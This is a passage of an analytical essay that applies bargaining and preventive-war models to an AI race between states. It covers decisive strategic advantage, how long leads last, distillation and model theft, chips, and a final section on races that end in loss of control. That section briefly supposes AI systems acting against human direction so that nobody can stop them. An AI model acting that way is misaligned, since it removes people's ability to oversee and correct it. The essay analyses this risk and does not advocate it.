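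A simple calculation, not Matthews's, shows why this matters. Suppose that each year B's existing lead is multiplied by ρ and a deal adds 0.02 to it. With λ at 0.5 and the cost of force, c, at 0.05, B can use its lead once that lead exceeds 0.1.

| Multiplier on the existing lead (ρ) | Lead after 5 years | Lead after 10 years | First year B can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.09 | never |
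| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 4 |

ρ can rise above 1 because producers learn by producing, profits pay for the next generation of equipment, and skilled people move to the leading firms. Imitation, theft and obsolescence push it down. In AI, whether ρ exceeds 1 depends on whether a leader's systems speed up its research more than followers gain by copying.

Grieco expected a worried state to prefer agreements it could leave quickly. Leaving protects A only if ρ is below 1. If ρ is 1.2 and A leaves after three years, B's lead is 0.07 at that point and still passes 0.1 two years later. If ρ is 0.8, the lead starts to shrink as soon as A leaves.

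### Peaceful erosion

When a state gives up something that makes its rival stronger, the rival can demand more next time. In his 1996 model, Fearon found that the weaker state usually doesn't fight to stop this before it goes too far.

Two states divide a territory. In each period B demands a new division, and A either accepts it or goes to war, which eliminates one of them. The shares they held in the previous period determine B's chance of winning, so A fights on better terms now than it will after a concession. Fearon shows that war never occurs in this model if three conditions hold:

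- the states can divide the territory as finely as they like;
- neither state likes risk for its own sake;
- B's chance of victory is a continuous function of what it holds, so a small enough concession changes that chance only slightly.

Under these conditions, B can always make a demand too small for A to fight over. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "salami tactics". Suppose B's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. B can then take another c(1 − δ)² in each period, where δ is the discount factor and c is now A's cost of war, measured in periods of the territory's yield. If δ is 0.9, the whole territory is worth ten periods of yield, so a cost of 1 equals 0.1 on the earlier scale. B takes 0.01 per period, and if it starts with half the territory, A disappears after about 50 periods. If territory had no effect on power, B could take 0.1 at once but nothing after that.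 So when territory brings power, A accepts only smaller demands but loses more in the end.

The outcome also depends on how steeply B's chance of winning rises with its share, x. With slope b, B wins with probability 1/2 + b(x − 1/2), bounded between 0 and 1. The table applies Fearon's solution with c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| Slope (b) | B's final share if it starts with 0.2 | B's final share if it starts with 0.5 |
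|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

At a slope of 0.5, the starting shares don't matter, because the state that gives up land loses strength slowly and soon has no reason to give up more. At 1.5, each concession weakens a state so much that it must make a larger one next time, and the initially weaker state is nearly or entirely eliminated. (B does better than A from an equal start because B makes all the demands. Fearon shows that the general pattern holds under other bargaining rules too.)

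If B's lead is the difference between the two shares, b is twice λ. The λ of 0.5 used earlier therefore gives b = 1, the border between a stable balance and a steady slide. A state can lose everything here without a war, so realists who warn about unequal gains have a stronger case than the absence of war would suggest.

### When power jumps

Continuity fails if a small concession greatly improves B's chance of victory. Fearon's example is a river halfway between two capitals. While each state holds its own bank, both can defend themselves, but a state that crosses the river can quickly conquer the other.

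Suppose B holds half the territory, up to the river, but has become strong enough to win a war with probability 0.7. With c at 1 for both states and δ at 0.9, war costs each the equivalent of 0.1 per period, so fighting is worth 0.6 to B and 0.2 to A. Both would prefer any lasting division that gave B between 0.6 and 0.8. But once B has any land on A's side of the river, it is certain to win a war. If A conceded a little land there, it would keep almost half the territory for one period and then have to accept whatever B demanded. That is worth about 0.05 per period to A, less than the 0.2 it expects from war, so A fights.

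B would gladly promise to stop at 0.7 if A could believe it. The war results from this commitment problem, but it also requires B to be dissatisfied with its half. If B's chance of winning were 0.55, war would be worth only 0.45 to it, so B would be content with its half and the river would not lead to war.

Indivisible goods can have the same effect, because B cannot make its demand smaller. Fearon finds that if states are patient enough and the territory comes in fixed pieces, moderate imbalances of power lead to war, while states that are roughly equal or extremely unequal remain at peace. Some transfers in AI are also indivisible. A rival that obtains a working copy of a model has the whole model, whereas a state can sell chips a thousand at a time.

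A decisive strategic advantage is a jump, like crossing the river. B's chance of winning rises to nearly 1 once its lead passes some threshold. If a deal would take B past that threshold, a slightly better price won't protect A. The two states could split the deal into instalments and stop before the threshold, but only if they knew where it was.

Uncertainty about the threshold can make the jump less abrupt. Suppose A thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between a lead of 0.2 and one of 0.6. Within that range, each extra 0.01 of lead adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance that B dominates. The risk to A then rises steeply but without a jump, which in Fearon's model tends to produce concessions instead of war. However, Fearon credits Wagner with the suggestion that leaders may believe they have a chance now and would certainly be crushed if they conceded any more. That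 belief can cause a war even if the true risk rises smoothly.

### Preventive war

A controls what it hands over in a deal, but it has much less control over what B's own laboratories produce. B may therefore become much stronger even if A concedes nothing. Fearon had set out the condition for a preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If B's chance of victory is p₁ now and will be p₂ in the next period, A attacks now when

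δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Under this condition, A attacks if war now is worth more to it than the best B can offer. B can give A everything at stake in the current period, worth 1, but cannot commit itself for later periods. From the next period on, A can count only on what war would be worth to it by then. With δ at 0.9, p₁ at 0.4 and c at 1, war now is worth 10 × 0.6 − 1 = 5 to A. If p₂ is 0.45, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5.5 − 1) = 5.05, so A waits. If p₂ is 0.46, only six percentage points above p₁, waiting is worth 4.96, so A attacks.

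The formula fails when war is very costly, because it assumes A would still be willing to fight later. A would rather submit and get nothing than fight a war that costs more than A could win. Even if B is certain to dominate later, A can have everything for one period without attacking and nothing afterwards, which is worth 1. War now is worth 6 − c. So if c is 5 or more, A never attacks, however large the coming shift.

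Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) treats preventive war as one case of a more general mechanism, in which large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down even when both states have complete information. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose B's chance of victory rises from 0.4 to 0.9. If this happens in one period, the left side of Fearon's condition is 0.41 and the right side is 0.01, so A attacks. If it rises by 0.05 in each of ten periods, the left side starts at 0.005 and then falls, so A never attacks, even though it ends up just as weak.

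B can compensate A during a slow shift, but has to leave A 95 per cent of what is at stake in the first period. If the shift is fast, A would need more than B can give it before the shift is complete. This is a better argument for slowing an AI race than the claim that slower progress leaves the weaker state better off in the end.

### The case for a decisive advantage

The argument that AI could produce such a shift assumes, first, that one state obtains powerful AI well before its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think there is some chance that the United States will do so. It already has several advantages in developing AI, and a small lead might compound into a much larger one. But rivals can copy published work, steal models and buy access to them, so an early lead might not grow.

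That lead must then produce military power before others catch up. Patell and Guest mention new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence operations, all of which they describe as speculative. An AI system might design a weapon in a week, but producing it and training units to use it could take three years. A rival two years behind would then have a comparable AI system before the leader had deployed the weapon. The leader could shorten the delay by automating its factories, but it would first have to build the machines.

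The new weapons must also protect the leader from retaliation. Patell and Guest cite several sceptics who argue that a leader would have to meet many demanding technical conditions at once to bring the expected harm below a disastrous level. Protection from retaliation is the weakest premise when the rival has a large nuclear arsenal, for the reasons Fearon gave in his essay on deterrence. The argument hardly depends on this premise when the rival has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, so AI might give the United States a decisive lead over many countries but not over China.

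Finally, Patell and Guest use a definition of decisive strategic advantage that requires its holder to be able to keep it indefinitely. A leader whose rivals would otherwise catch up in two years could meet this requirement only by using those two years to disarm them or shut down their AI projects. Whether the premise holds therefore depends partly on what the leader would be willing to do.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge this conclusion by questioning whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. Their doubt seems justified when the losers are nuclear powers. If, for illustration, each of the four premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all four hold is about 24 per cent. But a lead that falls short of domination could still exceed the threshold in Powell's condition.

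A might still attack without being convinced that B will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose B has a probability q of becoming certain to win in the next period, and otherwise its chance of winning stays at 0.4. With δ still at 0.9, the table shows how high q must be before A prefers war.

| Cost of war to A, in periods (c) | Probability of a decisive advantage above which A attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
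| 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.44 |
| 5 or more | A never attacks |

If the losses from war (c) would be small, a one-in-nine chance is enough to make a preventive war worthwhile. Between nuclear powers, c should be far above 5 for most disputes, which would rule out a preventive war. But Patell and Guest warn that a government might accept the risk of nuclear escalation if it thought its survival as an independent state was at stake. Sabotage might still be worthwhile even where the losses from war would be too great.

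### Whether a leader could promise restraint

A would have no reason to attack if B could credibly promise not to exploit its lead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise through what they call a strategy of restraint. The United States would still be free to build powerful AI and grow richer with it, but would not use it to threaten its adversaries' survival as states.

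They identify two problems that make this harder than an ordinary promise. A penalty that deters the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. Its intentions might also change, because new leaders take office and a government that has never had overwhelming power cannot know how it would use that power.

The paper's appendix models the problem as a game. The leader makes a commitment, and its rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose breaking the commitment carries a penalty m, and domination is worth V to an aggressive leader. The commitment holds only if m is at least V. If domination is worth 100 and the penalty is a loss of reputation worth 20, an aggressive leader would make the commitment, wait until it was strong enough, and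 break it.

Reputation is a poor safeguard here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a state that had outgrown them. Patell and Guest think the United States would still have some reason to keep its promises, since it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, but they doubt that would be enough.

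Costs that the leader pays whether or not it keeps its word are even less convincing as reassurance. Mobilising troops in a crisis can show resolve, because a government that didn't care about the outcome would not pay for it. But an aggressive state approaching a decisive advantage has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful one has, so it would pay at least as much to seem harmless. Private diplomatic assurances cost nothing and prove little by themselves, although regular talks can help each side notice when the other's aims are changing.

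Deposits are more promising because the leader gets them back, or continues to benefit from them, only if it keeps its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the leader than domination, and a state strong enough to defeat its rivals might be able to recover the chips by force.

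The United States could also try to make exploitation impossible. It might build AI systems that refuse to help design certain weapons, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would be fully reassured if they were certain that such limits worked. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would also have to be sure that no secret data centre was training an unrestricted model. Even a restricted system might make scientific discoveries that the military could later turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the restrictions.

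More ordinary measures could add a little credibility, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, or giving Congress more control over the use of force. But one proposed American law would have covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so it might not have applied to a first strike by machines that was over in an hour. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were close.

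Patell and Guest find that promises are weakest when a rival is certain that the United States alone will obtain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. They are more hopeful about promises when the rival has doubts. In their model, the rival goes to war if the chance of being exploited, multiplied by the harm from exploitation, exceeds the harm from war. Suppose the harm from exploitation is 10 and the harm from war is 4, so the rival attacks if the chance of being exploited is above 40 per cent. Suppose also that the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then exploit the rival. Multiplied together, these give a 24 per cent chance of being exploited, so the rival does not attack.

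If progress in AI removed the first two doubts, the figure would rise to 80 per cent. Promises would then have to halve the rival's estimate of American aggressiveness to prevent a war. That effect might need to last only for a limited time, since the rival may expect to catch up or find another source of strength. But an agreement that prevents a decisive advantage requires less trust from the rival than a promise not to use one, provided the rival can verify the agreement.

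## How fast AI leads grow and how long they last

Whether a rival needs to fear domination by the United States depends partly on how far ahead the United States can get before others catch up. Analysts usually measure AI leads in months, but the capability gap can grow or shrink while the lead stays at four months, depending on whether capability growth speeds up or slows down.

### Steady, slowing and accelerating growth

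Suppose two states both double their AI capability every D months and one leads by L months. The leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. If the lead and the doubling time are both four months, the ratio is 2, and it stays at 2 as long as both states keep doubling at that rate. The absolute gap still grows. If the follower starts at 1 and the leader at 2, they reach 8 and 16 a year later, so the gap has risen from 1 to 8.

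Fearon's formula for the chance of winning a war depends only on the ratio of resources, so this leader gains nothing by waiting. The absolute gap matters more if the leader needs a fixed surplus, such as 5,000 more interceptors than its rival has missiles.

If both states speed up together, perhaps because chips become cheaper for everyone, the ratio of their capabilities stays the same but the lead in months shrinks. A twofold lead is eight months when capability doubles every eight months, but four months when it doubles every four.

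The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises only if the leader grows faster. It might do so by adding computing power faster. The greater worry is that its growth rate will rise with its capability, because its AI systems help to build their successors. Suppose each developer's capability is inversely proportional to the time left before a fixed date, and the follower's date comes four months after the leader's. When the follower is 12 months from its date, the leader is 8 months from its own, and the ratio is 12/8, or 1.5. When the follower is 6 months away, the leader is 2 months away, and the ratio is 6/2, or 3.

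Growth can also slow down. Suppose capability rises with the square of the time since a state began its programme, and the leader began 16 months ago and the follower 12. The table compares the three cases, each with a four-month lead.

| Months from now | Ratio if growth slows | Ratio with steady doubling | Ratio if growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
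| 6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose AI capability translates directly into military strength, and the leader's chance of victory equals its share of the two states' total. If each state holds half of what is at stake and the cost of force is 0.2, the leader meets Powell's condition only when its chance of victory is above 0.7, which requires a capability ratio above 7 to 3. The leader never reaches that ratio if growth is steady or slowing. If growth accelerates, it does so in five months, even though its initial advantage is smallest in that case.

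Capability can't become infinite, so the acceleration must end. If the leader's capability reaches a ceiling one month before the fixed date, the ratio peaks at 5 and the follower reaches the same ceiling four months later. The lead would be large but brief, so the leader would have a reason to use it quickly.

### How explosive growth could be

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics of this acceleration. The usual model makes the rate of improvement proportional to Aʳ, where A is a measure of AI capability. Growth is slower than exponential when r is below 1, exponential when r is exactly 1, and headed for infinity at a finite date when r is above 1. (The columns of the table correspond to r = 1/2, 1 and 2.)

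Ord objects that this model treats improvement as continuous, although developers must build and train each new system before it can help with the next. He calls the time this takes the generation time. Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. For example, if the first generation takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If each generation must take at least a month, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each one adds.

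That makes the most extreme scenario less likely, but it does little to reassure a follower. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose two states follow the same growth path four months apart, and each state's total number of capability doublings doubles every year. When the follower has completed two doublings, the leader is 1.4 times as capable. A year later the leader is 2.1 times as capable, and a year after that, 4.2 times. Ord expects AI-driven research to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

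### Whether AI research is accelerating itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions needed for AI progress to accelerate without growth in the number of researchers or chips. It models algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability.

Two feedback loops affect it. Past progress makes further progress easier or, more often, harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that a 1 per cent change in another causes. Progress accelerates by itself when

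e₁ + e₂e₃ > 1,

where e₁ is the effect of existing efficiency on the pace of improvement, e₂ is the effect of AI capability on that pace, and e₃ is the effect of efficiency on capability. The total plays the same part as Ord's r. If, for illustration, the three values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.7 and progress slows unless developers keep adding people and chips. If models become twice as useful to researchers, so that e₂ is 1, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

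To estimate where AI stands now, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining models' results on many tests. Acceleration would require each extra point to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. They stress that the estimate is rough and that the figure has been rising.

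Feedback below the threshold can still leave a follower far behind. Suppose the leader always has twice the follower's research effort, both increase their effort at the same rate, and neither copies the other. In a simple version of the model, the leader's efficiency eventually settles at twice the follower's if the total elasticity is 0, four times if it is 0.5, and 32 times if it is 0.8. A head start alone fades in all three cases, so below the threshold, a lasting advantage in researchers and chips matters more than starting earlier.

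The feedback could also weaken as AI improves, because research might run short of human judgement, data, or computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help more with some parts of the work than others, especially where results are easy to check, and that this unevenness will produce temporary growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises by only 82 per cent. However much that process improves, overall efficiency can't more than double.

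Evidence from inside the companies is also consistent with real but limited feedback. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development. One such test requires a model to reproduce published research, which is easier than deciding what to study next. AI systems' scores on it rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near-perfect 15 months later.

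Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In August, the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, even though Claude had written a large majority of the code recently added to the company's products and systems.

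According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's main constraint is now people's time to review code. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, the computer science rule that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster.

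There is some reason to doubt such self-assessments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The 9 per cent figure has a similar weakness, since it draws on reports of how much AI helps engineers. METR also warned that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it, so a lead could widen while people still do some of the work.

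The evidence therefore supports a case between the table's steady and accelerating columns. AI already helps its developers meaningfully, but nobody has shown that a leader's advantage now compounds faster than obstacles and imitation reduce it.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI finds that individual models rarely lead its index for long. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These are leads over all competing models, most of which came from other American companies. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, so America's lead over other countries has lasted much longer.

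Epoch AI measures a country's lag as the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes the same kind of comparison using only cyber tests, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI has also estimated how far open-weight models lag in cyber tasks. The American standards agency NIST tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's figure because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

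| Comparison | Follower's lag in months | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Chinese open-weight and frontier models, cyber only | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | about 8 | NIST |
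| Chinese and American models, including unreleased ones | about 9 | ChinaTalk |

The estimates agree fairly well, given how much their methods differ. A lag of four to nine months is long enough to matter if growth accelerates sharply, but much shorter than the years armies and industries take to re-equip.

The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published in November 2026, suggests that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, though this is a projection. Mozilla had earlier estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

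In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out that all these figures are also backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which may differ from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader is twice as capable and doubles every four months, while the follower doubles every six. The follower is four months behind by the backward-looking measure, but needs six months to reach the leader's current level. A year later, it is eight months behind by the same measure.

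### Imitation and theft

Followers stay close partly because following is easier than leading. Epoch AI describes how ideas spread through gossip, researchers changing jobs, and attempts to reconstruct a competitor's work from public information. Knowing that something is possible also leads other laboratories to put more effort into it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

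ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. These developers can train on another company's outputs (distillation), use methods that others have already proved, and buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months after it first goes on sale. ChinaTalk takes its figures for distillation from IFP, an American think tank. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months.

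If the lead shrinks by the same number of months each time the follower doubles its computing power, these numbers imply a little over three months per doubling. Distillation would then help Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their computing power. Likewise, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose only about three months of their lead. This is a rough rule, and ChinaTalk considers the evidence for the distillation estimate scarce.

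Anthropic says distillation happens on a large scale. ChinaTalk reports that the company attributed about 13 million exchanges with its models to a campaign by MiniMax and 151 million to one by Alibaba. Anthropic and OpenAI have since hidden their models' full reasoning and tried to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent.

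The defences may be weaker than this suggests. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' exchanges as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, its users can still see the code and many of the steps it takes, and a follower can check the code by running it. Coding is also the skill that contributes most directly to building new AI, so the ability most likely to speed up a leader's progress is among the easiest to copy.

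A simple calculation shows how copying limits a lead. Suppose that each month the leader's greater resources add half a month to its lead, while copying removes a fourteenth of the existing lead. The lead settles at seven months, where the two effects cancel. If better defences then halve the rate of copying, the lead grows to only about nine and a half months after a year, though it eventually settles at 14. Stronger defences might therefore take years to have their full effect.

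Holding models back would also slow followers, because they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might change little or even widen. The apparent gap, which depends on release dates, would shrink at first.

A follower that stole the leader's model weights would close the gap at once, at least for that model. In the example of accelerating growth, the theft would multiply the follower's capability by 1.5 if it were 12 months from its fixed date, and by 3 if it were six months away. Acceleration therefore makes theft more valuable as well as making the lead more dangerous. The follower would still need chips to use the stolen model on a large scale.

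### Chips and money

Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, has put the American advantage in computing power at ten to a hundred times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. IFP's figure of 16 is near the bottom of that range.

China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 but cost a third as much. The United States still leads in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, though China is catching up. Cheap chips help only if factories can produce enough of them and power stations can supply the extra electricity.

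Chinese developers have also obtained restricted Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and have rented computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware says the United States has tightened its rules on such rentals and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. Export controls can lengthen the lag for some time while giving Chinese companies more reason to replace the chips they cannot buy.

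A leader can also spend its revenue on chips and data, which produce better models and more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their model and consider it obvious that the loop already operates within AI companies. Followers can weaken it by undercutting the leader's prices. Axios reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed near the frontier in July 2026 at 40 per cent lower cost, which put pressure on American companies to cut prices and to justify their spending on data centres.

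Cheap models also hurt the companies that make them. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence expects that China's AI industry may not make a profit until 2030, according to *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* in The Straits Times. A government that cared about relative gains might accept those losses to deny a rival the money for its next generation of chips, but private investors are unlikely to accept them for ever.

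### Why test scores can disagree

The same analyst concluded in October 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. This comparison used LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The gap was 28 per cent on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which Tom's Hardware quoted in November. The leading American model scored 65 on that index and the leading Chinese one 47. Newer American models and a change in the index's methods explain part of the difference between the two gaps.

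Percentage differences in test scores mean little by themselves. Near the top of a test, even a much better model has few points left to gain. Small differences in reliability can also have large effects on long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time finishes 61 per cent.

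Stanford University's institute for AI research (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449. On the standard scale for such ratings, judges would prefer the American model about 58 per cent of the time. That lead may matter a lot to a company selling chatbots, but it is weak evidence of which model would be better at finding a flaw in a military network.

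Release timing can also make a steady lead appear to come and go. If both countries release a new generation every six months, and the follower releases each one four months after the leader, the leader is one generation ahead for four months and level for two. An observer who compared them only in those two months would conclude that the follower had caught up.

### From better models to greater power

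Even accurate test scores for the best models don't measure how many copies each country can run. Ord's paper treats the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. If two countries had identical models but one had 16 times the computing power, it could have 16 times as many AI workers. Test scores can therefore understate the American advantage.

They can understate China's strengths too. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford's findings that private investment in AI was 23 times as high in the United States as in China, but that China led in energy infrastructure and installed industrial robots at nine times the American rate. A country with more robots and factories may find it easier to mass-produce drones from a good design.

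This conversion takes time. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states gain lasting economic power by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, through many industries. He thinks this matters more than inventing the technology first or dominating the most glamorous new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its factories. Ding gives much of the credit to the United States' wide base of trained engineers.

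For AI, this argument implies that a seven-month lead can matter less than how quickly each country adopts the technology. Suppose a new model spreads evenly through the leading country over three years, and the follower obtains an equally good one seven months later. If the follower adopts it at the same speed, the leader is never more than about 19 percentage points of adoption ahead. If the follower needs only two years, it overtakes the leader 21 months after the leader's model began to spread.

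Similarly, CNAS does not expect AGI to bring geopolitical dominance automatically. A state would first have to find tasks that AGI could do and that were worth the price. It could then gain power through faster economic growth, influence over the information people see, or new military capabilities, though each route has its own obstacles.

Adoption data support the view that access alone is not enough. Anthropic compared countries' use of Claude with the size of their working-age populations in September 2025. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as its population would suggest and Canada 2.9 times, but India only 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2. Use rose strongly with national income. These figures do not show which of the two main rivals is adopting AI faster, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. They also measure how much people use a chatbot rather than what they gain from it.

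In a January 2026 report on Claude's use, Anthropic found that the model succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. A company can therefore adopt AI widely and still need its staff for the longest projects. Cunningham and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, in which AI gets better quickly at narrow tasks such as improving algorithms, but much more slowly at the wider range of work an economy needs. A leader could then be years ahead on research tests without becoming much richer.

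Ding's argument applies less well to uses that don't require adoption by the wider economy. A few hundred people at one company can start using a new model for AI research within days, and an intelligence agency can start using one for hacking just as quickly. In these areas, a lead of a few months is usable almost at once. But cyber operations are cheap and rarely win major concessions, and faster research strengthens a state only if it leads to something the state can deploy.

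The length of the lag also affects how much a rival gains from a deal. If A sells B access to a model that B would have matched in seven months anyway, B's direct advantage lasts about seven months. If A sells enough chips to double the computing power of B's developers, A's lead shrinks by roughly three months and stays shorter for as long as the chips remain competitive. A therefore has more reason to worry about selling the chips, even if the model looks more impressive at first.

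## What changes when a race could harm every state

In the analysis so far, the worst outcome of a race for A has been that B ends up stronger. A race to build frontier AI could also end in a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human direction, nobody can stop them, and every state is harmed. The 1991 models don't include this outcome. In Powell's model, war harms both sides, but one of them still wins.

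### How the older models count a shared loss

This comparison applies the formulas of Grieco, Powell and Snidal to a case they did not consider. Suppose A and B would each lose C units from a loss of control. In Grieco's formula, the gap between them stays the same, so A's utility falls by the full C. Powell's states care only about what they themselves have, so A's utility again falls by C. In Snidal's formula for two states, A's own loss lowers its utility by C, but B's loss raises it by rC, so A's utility falls by only C(1 − r). If r is 0.5, a loss of 100 units each is as bad for A as losing 50 alone, and if r is 1, the shared loss does not change A's utility.

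Grieco and Snidal mostly use different units here, which makes them seem to disagree. Multiplying Snidal's utility by 1 + k gives Grieco's, which counts a shared loss in full and counts each unit that A alone gains as 1 + k. Suppose racing would bring A 10 units and B none, with a 15 per cent chance that both lose 100. The expected shared loss is 15, so a state that ignored gaps would not race. Under Grieco's formula, A races if 10(1 + k) is more than 15, which means k above 0.5. Under Snidal's, A races if 10 is more than 15(1 − r), which means r above 1/3 and is the same condition. Sensitivity to gaps doesn't make the disaster any less bad for A, but it makes A willing to accept more risk for a lead.

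As with public goods, having more states makes no difference, and A still counts C(1 − r).

The result is stranger when both states would lose everything than when they would lose equal amounts. Suppose A has 40 units and B has 60. Total ruin would take A's utility from 40 − 60r to zero, which is an improvement if r is above 2/3. It is hard to believe that any government would see ruin as an improvement. This favours Powell's account of where sensitivity to relative gains comes from, because a state that worries about B's lead only because B might destroy it has no reason to welcome destruction.

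### Pausing or racing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead two superpowers to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. Each state chooses to race or to pause. A state that pauses halts for a time to make its system as safe as possible, so it moves more slowly but can still win. Four quantities decide which choice is better:

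- the capability gap, which combines the leader's advantages in computing power, research and wealth;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much worse off the loser is than the winner (it is not the partner's payoff W in Grieco's formula);
- the cost of uncontrolled AI, C, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which determines how often the weaker state wins anyway.

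The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, and a loss of control gives both states −C. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that paused has no chance of losing it.

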